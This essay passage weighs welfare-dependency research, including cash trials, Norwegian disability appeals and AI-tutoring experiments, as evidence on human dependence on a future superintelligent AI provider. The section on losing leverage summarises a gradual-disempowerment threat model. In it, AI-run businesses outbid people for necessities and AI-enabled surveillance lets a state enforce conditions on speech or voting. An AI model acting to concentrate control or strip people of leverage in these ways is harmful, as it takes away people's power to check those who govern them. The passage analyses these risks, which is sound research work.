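British politicians have spoken of families in which three generations have never worked. Tracy Shildrick, Robert MacDonald and colleagues looked for such families for *Are "cultures of worklessness" passed down the generations?* (2012) and found none. They searched very poor neighbourhoods in Glasgow and in Middlesbrough, on Teesside, where unemployment had been high for decades. They asked local organisations to put them in touch with such families and also tried to recruit residents directly.

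The researchers then widened the search to families in which a parent had been out of work for years and a grown-up child was also out of work, and interviewed 20 such families. The parents described illness, addiction, violence and poor schooling, often several at once. They wanted their children to do better than they had, and the children generally wanted jobs.

An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no such family exists, and the families most detached from work may also be the ones that avoid researchers. But if such families were at all common, these neighbourhoods were a good place to find them. The bigger limitation is that three generations without anyone ever having a job is an extreme claim, which makes it easy to argue against. The work norm could be weakening even in families where everyone has worked occasionally.

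People out of work also have an obvious reason to tell an interviewer that they want a job. *Formative personal experiences* (Van Hootegem, Helgøy and Nemčok, 2024) describes research on "othering", in which claimants protect their self-image by distancing themselves from others they consider undeserving. Claimants who do this may be exaggerating their own efforts to find work, but they would have little reason to distance themselves if the people around them thought living on benefits was perfectly respectable.

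The interviews therefore suggest that recipients still know the work norm and judge themselves by it, but they don't show that recipients live by it. This is consistent with Mead's view of the poor. People's behavior when the terms changed, as in the Canadian trial, is better evidence of their willingness to work.

### Attitudes before and after a claim

Questioning the same people before and after they claim is the most direct way to find out whether receiving benefits changes their attitudes. Van Hootegem and colleagues did this with a Norwegian survey conducted three times between 2014 and 2017. Those who went on benefits came to believe welfare abuse was less common than they had thought.

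The survey asked about other people's honesty, not about whether those who can work should, so this result doesn't establish that disapproval fades once people claim, though critics could read it that way. New claimants may have met others in the same position and found that most had good reasons for claiming, or they may have taken a kinder view of a group they now belonged to.

None of these studies shows that receiving welfare weakened anyone's work norm. The cash trials that included questions about work found no sign of such an effect either, but they lasted only a few years, and the Swedish records suggest that restraint in claiming benefits may take decades to weaken. A much better test than any of these would be to survey Norwegian families who drew lenient and strict judges in disability appeals, asking parents and children about work many years later.

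## What the evidence implies about dependence on a superintelligent provider

A superintelligent provider would be an AI that is far more capable than people and supplies most of what they need. Nobody has built one, but the prospect has revived the debate over dependency. Some people expect us to decline into comfortable idleness, while others think most of us would do well if we no longer had to earn a living.

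### Decline or flourishing

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is one of the optimists. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argues that a task doesn't become meaningless because an AI could do it better. He enjoys swimming, video games and cycling up mountains, though none of these has economic value and other people are much better at them. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people who want achievement could spend years on a very difficult project. He finds it harder to say how people would make a living once AI is so cheap and capable that they have nothing left to sell.

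In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. He takes the possible loss of purpose seriously and suggests that people could set themselves artificial challenges, as they already do in games. The economist Tyler Cowen expects the opposite problem for the foreseeable future, because so much will be at stake that people will have more meaning than they can handle.

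On the pessimistic view, an AI can make people dependent without being hostile. It does what they ask, they welcome each bit of effort it saves them, and after a generation or two they can do little for themselves. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Universal Basic Income Is Still a Bad Idea* similarly argues that a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would trap millions in "dependency and purposelessness". Amodei also raises this fear in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he imagines AI systems that tell people what to do and say at every moment, giving them a "good" life without freedom or pride in what they do.

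Several writers apply welfare evidence to this argument. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, funded the trial that paid people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month. The Week's *Big Tech's answer for AI-driven job loss* quotes him asking whether people given free money "sit around and play video games" or "create new things". On average, recipients took a little more leisure, and there was no clear rise in new businesses. The Cato Institute warns against a basic income as the answer to AI, concluding from this trial that "passive dependency grew". That conclusion is too strong, since most recipients kept working and some evidence suggests that they came to value work more. The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show* uses the American pilots to make a case similar to Cato's.

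ECAEF, a free-market foundation, argues that welfare programmes are already a rough proxy for a basic income, so we needn't speculate. But the proxy is very rough, because welfare goes to people who are already in trouble, pays them little and takes much of it back if they earn. It is weak evidence of how a healthy graduate would behave with a generous income that never shrinks.

### Losing the will and losing the leverage

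Warnings about dependence on AI often mix the prediction that people lose motivation and skill when someone else provides for them with the prediction that they lose bargaining power once nobody needs their labour. Welfare research tests only the first prediction.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people have bargaining power because economies and governments can't run without them, which is partly why these systems serve people fairly well. About 60 percent of American national income goes to workers, and household spending then steers what firms produce. If AI does the work more cheaply, most of that income will no longer go to workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has little reason to care what its citizens want.

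In the milder version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through a basic income, but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities are too expensive. Amodei shares part of this worry, writing that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole.

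Oil states are the nearest existing comparison, because their governments depend less on their citizens' work and taxes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. Child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats share such wealth when they fear a revolt. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved over $300,000 per citizen.

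A government can treat people well without needing their labour if those people can vote it out or threaten it. AI might weaken their ability to threaten it, since a state with automated surveillance and weapons has less to fear from a crowd. Oil states are only a partial test of how governments treat people whose labour they don't need, because they still need some workers.

Every recipient in the welfare studies lived in a country that needed workers and taxpayers, so the studies can't test Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people lose economic leverage when their labour is no longer needed. A skilled, motivated person has no more of this leverage than an idle one if nobody needs either of them to work, and programmes that restore motivation would not change that.

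### What would become of each mechanism

A provider with plenty to give could pay everyone the same amount whatever they earn, as Alaska does, so people would not lose benefits by earning more. That would remove one cause of poor financial returns from work, the best-supported explanation for long stays on welfare. But if an AI keeps accounts for pennies, a bookkeeper will gain almost nothing from working, even if she keeps all her pay. She might then stop working for a sensible reason, as Murray's Harold did.

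Employers' suspicion of claimants would probably vanish too, since employers can't infer anything about a person from a payment that everybody receives. Stigma should fade for the same reason, as it has for retired people on Social Security. Nobody would need to learn how to claim an automatic payment. Stigma could come back if the provider gave some people more than others. In one economy that Amodei considers, AI systems hand out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, so a small share would look like a judgment against the person who received it.

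If the provider supported everyone, pre-existing differences between recipients and non-recipients would no longer make provision look like a trap. Researchers would also lose the comparison groups that almost every result in this field depends on.

With a superintelligent provider, the shortage of jobs that Wilson blamed would affect nearly everyone. He expected people's habits to recover when work returned, but here it might never return. The neighbourhoods he described were also very poor, so we can't tell how much of the change in habits came from lacking work and how much from lacking money. A generous provider would remove the poverty but leave the joblessness, and nobody has studied that combination across a whole society.

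Some of the benefits of support in childhood should carry over to life under a superintelligent provider. Mothers' pensions and food stamps seem to have lengthened children's lives, and there is no obvious reason why better food and medical care would stop helping. The children's gains in earnings are less likely to carry over, because they came in economies that paid for human skill.

Whether people learned helplessness would depend on how much control they had. A provider that delivered what people asked for, without requiring appointments or rent receipts, could leave them with more control than any welfare office does. But if it arranged their lives for them, they might learn that nothing they did made a difference, however kindly it treated them.

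Dependence on an AI could erode skills well beyond those used in jobs. Someone who lives on welfare may forget how to keep accounts for a firm, but she still has to run a household on very little money, argue with her landlord and help with homework. An AI could do much of this for her. Kulveit and colleagues add that people and firms have less reason to develop an ability once they expect AI to replace it, so skills could start to decline before AI can replace them.

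The effect on norms is the hardest to predict, because no study has observed a society where almost nobody needs to work. The work norm applies only to people who can support themselves by working, so if few people can, hardly anyone breaks it by living on what the AI provides. People might instead come to expect everyone to contribute in some other way, such as caring for relatives or running a football club, or they might not replace the work norm at all.

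If the provider gives everyone the same and wages are negligible, effort brings no material reward. In Lindbeck and Nyberg's model, parents would then have no financial reason to teach their children to be ashamed of failing, because they would never have to rescue them as adults. But the model leaves out curiosity, affection and the wish to impress other people, which Amodei and Bostrom are counting on.

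### Why the studies may not scale up

Cash trials pay a few people who live among a working majority. If people also work less because those around them do, the effect of paying everyone will be larger than a trial can show. Suppose a payment directly lowers the share of people in the labour market by d percentage points, and each further one-point fall among the people they look to lowers their own participation by k points. As each group copies the last, the total fall approaches

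d + kd + k²d + … = d / (1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. In Texas and Illinois, d was 4.1. The only estimates of k in this literature come from Ljunge's study of Swedish sick leave, where they ranged from about 0.12 to between 0.7 and 0.8.

| Influence of other people (k) | Total fall in the labour market, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 |
| 0.12 | 4.7 |
| 0.47 | 7.7 |
| 0.75 | 16.4 |

These figures show that we could know the result of a trial exactly and still be wrong by a factor of four about a whole society. They are not forecasts, since claiming a day of sick pay is very different from giving up work. At k = 1 or above, the sum grows without limit, which is roughly what happens past the tipping point in the model of norms. Extra spending could also have the opposite effect, as it seems to have done in Alaska.

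Most trials also lasted only a few years, and recipients knew the money would stop. Santens, who advocates basic income, describes a study of Brazilians with pensions for life, some worth nearly three times national median earnings. Their earnings fell by 8 cents for each dollar of pension, and after seven years the pensions had reduced employment among them by 10 percent.

A loss of 8 cents in earnings per dollar received can be a large cut in work when the payment is large. A median earner who received three times her wage and stopped working would lose only 33 cents per dollar. On the largest pensions, a loss of 8 cents per dollar would be about a quarter of median earnings. Still, most recipients evidently kept working despite having an income for life. They were a privileged group in a country where most people work, so their behavior doesn't show what would happen if everyone had such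 a pension.

The people in the strongest studies were unusual as well. The Norwegian judges changed the outcome only for recipients whose appeals could have gone either way, and the long-term welfare recipients in the Canadian trial had less schooling than most people. A superintelligent provider would also support engineers, nurses and people who love their jobs. These people might find it easier to fill their time, or they might miss work more.

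Finally, people can leave welfare. Even among long-term recipients in the Canadian control group, more than half had done so within six years. They could leave because employers still wanted to hire them, which might not be true of people who depended on a superintelligent provider.

### What AI help does to unaided ability

Trials of people using AI today give more direct evidence on skill and persistence. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. About half, chosen at random, had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar while they worked through maths or reading problems. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem without penalty, so skipping was a measure of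 giving up.

| Last three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment used a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically reliable, though it was reliable in the reading experiment.

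In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. This group solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for people who had asked for hints and 77 percent for people who never had AI. The answer group and the hint group had done about equally well beforehand. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may already have been less interested in the task.

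Grace Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. That sounds a little like learned helplessness, though the AI users had too much success rather than too little. A simpler explanation is that the control group had just practised on eleven or twelve problems and the AI users hadn't. The experiments took about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so they can't show whether the effect lasts or grows.

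Longer studies also find losses. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised the students' scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered their scores on later exams taken without AI by 17 percent. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a version of the GPT-4 tutor designed to guide students largely removed the harm.

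*Epistemic Transfer* also reports that, after their clinics introduced AI, doctors performing colonoscopies without it found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before. This is worrying because these were experienced professionals with good reason to maintain their skills. But it is a before-and-after comparison, and other things may have changed in the clinics.

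People may not notice such losses. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had used AI did not do reliably better when they later worked alone than those who had not, but they rated their success higher. Someone who overestimates what she can do unaided sees little reason to practise.

### Tutoring trials that disagree

Studies of AI tutors help test whether AI help always weakens people, and their results are mixed. Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would add an AI tutor to their courses. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th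 percentile. Students also participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students offered the tutor ever used it. Grades fell by an average of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses. If only users were affected, their grades must have fallen by about 1.9 standard deviations on average, enough to take a student from the middle of the class into the bottom 3 percent. An effect that large is hard to believe when many of them opened the chatbot only once. With so few instructors in the lottery, differences in how they taught or graded may explain much of the result, so it is weak evidence that AI tutoring makes students less capable.

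Google's trial with 1,763 secondary-school students in Sierra Leone points the other way. Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026) announced the results, and Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) gives the details. Over eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini in about half of their maths lessons. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classes, though the true effect could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google has an interest in a positive result, but an outside organisation designed and ran the tests.

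The two trials differ in several ways that might matter. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned the lessons, students worked in pairs, and 76 percent of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions, while only 2 percent gave direct solutions. In Maryland, only two instructors had the chatbot set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. Jing Liu and colleagues found that about 74 percent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and less than 1 percent were for feedback on their own work. Qualified teachers are also scarce in Sierra Leone, so students there may have had weaker alternatives to Gemini.

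Other trials suggest that good results are not due to chance. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations on exams that students mostly sat in person with pen and paper. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Guiding questions may not be essential. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* summarises an experiment in which 334 university students prepared for an economics exam and were paid for doing well. Those with unrestricted access to an AI tutor learned more without reading less.

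The gains and losses may be unevenly distributed. In Sierra Leone, the effect was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation a student started ahead. By that estimate, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and one equally far below gained about 0.06. In Maryland, the estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university. If this pattern holds, dependence on AI might do the most harm to the least skilled people.

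All these students also had reasons to learn, such as an exam, a degree or a future job. A superintelligent provider might remove those reasons. The tutoring trials therefore show that AI can help people learn a skill they want, but not that they would still want it without those reasons. A randomised trial described in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) hints at a problem even now, because students found AI-assisted classes less interesting and less important.

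### Does dependence matter if the provider is reliable?

Nearly everyone in a rich country depends on farmers and power stations, and few people think this has damaged their character. If the provider never failed and never asked for anything, losing the ability to do without it might be no worse than losing the ability to thresh wheat. Someone could still object that a life without necessary effort is a poor one, and welfare research can't settle what makes a life good.

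People's abilities would matter a great deal if the provider failed. The families that Michigan cut off welfare earned back very little of what they lost, even though they still had employers, food assistance and relatives with jobs. If a provider that served everyone failed, the whole population would be looking for food and work at once, with few working firms and few people who remembered how to run them. This danger comes from everyone depending on the same provider, and it would exist even if provision had not made anybody less willing to work.

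A provider that attached conditions to its support would pose a different problem. Under conditions such as the Arkansas work requirement, people can lose support they are entitled to because they can't cope with the reporting. A capable AI could check compliance without any forms, which would spare them this. The same checking would also make every condition much easier to enforce, including conditions on what people say or how they vote.

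Sparer's complaint that welfare recipients really depended on the whim of the caseworker applies more strongly to a superintelligent provider. A mother who disliked the welfare office's demands could sometimes take a job, move to another state or turn to relatives. If one system supplied everybody, she would have nowhere else to go. *All Watched Over*, a 2026 essay by an AI safety researcher, objects to Amodei's suggestion for this reason. It compares AI systems to parents in charge of human children, because the systems would decide what to reward.

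### Which predictions deserve more confidence

The safest prediction is that most people would do less paid work if they could live well without it. The cash trials and the Brazilian pensions both support this, though they can't show how much less people would work. People would also be fairly likely to lose particular abilities if they let AI do the work for them. The evidence for this comes from the experiments with fractions and reading, the high-school trial and perhaps the colonoscopy records.

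There is much less support for a general collapse of the will to act. Welfare recipients often took jobs when the terms improved, and the few trials that measured attitudes to work found no loss of commitment. It is even less certain that decline would pass from parents to children, because what Norwegian children learned from their parents' disability awards seems to have been specific to one programme. These findings come from societies where work was normal, so they make decline seem less likely but do not rule it out.

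Confident predictions of flourishing deserve no more trust. The cash payments in Texas and Illinois made recipients happier for only about a year. Amodei enjoys his hobbies alongside a demanding job, so his experience is weak evidence of how people would fare with only hobbies for forty years.

The loss of bargaining power is a serious possibility, though the case for it rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and a loose analogy with oil states. Welfare studies would not have detected such a loss, so their lack of support is no reason to dismiss it. It may also be more dangerous than a loss of motivation, which people can sometimes recover, because people without bargaining power may have no means of getting it back.

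### What kind of provider the evidence favours

The evidence favours a provider that gives people resources as a firm right and doesn't take them back when they earn or build something of their own. The provider should also give long notice of any change, since such notice may have helped some of the Michigan families earn more.

The AI should also behave differently when people are trying to learn. Someone checking a train time only needs the answer, but a student needs questions, hints and some time without help. Doctors, engineers and anyone else whose skills would be essential if the AI failed may also need regular practice without it. Bastani's results suggest that a better-designed tutor can prevent much of the harm, but Grace Liu and colleagues doubt that better design is enough while a quick answer is always available.

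*Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) asks whether governments should protect jobs, perhaps through a job guarantee, as well as replace lost income if they believe nothing can replace the meaning people get from work. The Canadian supplement slightly supports protecting jobs, since parents who were offered it became a little more hopeful about their lives. But they had taken jobs that employers wanted done. A job that exists only to keep someone busy might not have the same effect, and it would give that person no bargaining power.

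Welfare research is less useful for deciding who should control the provider. *All Watched Over* argues that nobody, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. A reader replied that those who use AI to pursue money and power would gradually outgrow everyone else, and would be harder to stop in a decentralised world. Both points seem right, but benefit trials provide no evidence on either.

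The political history of welfare is a little more useful. Congress ended poor mothers' right to AFDC, whereas Alaska's dividend, which goes to every resident, has survived. Two programmes prove very little, but they suggest that support is safer when the people who could vote to end it also receive it, though only while their votes count.
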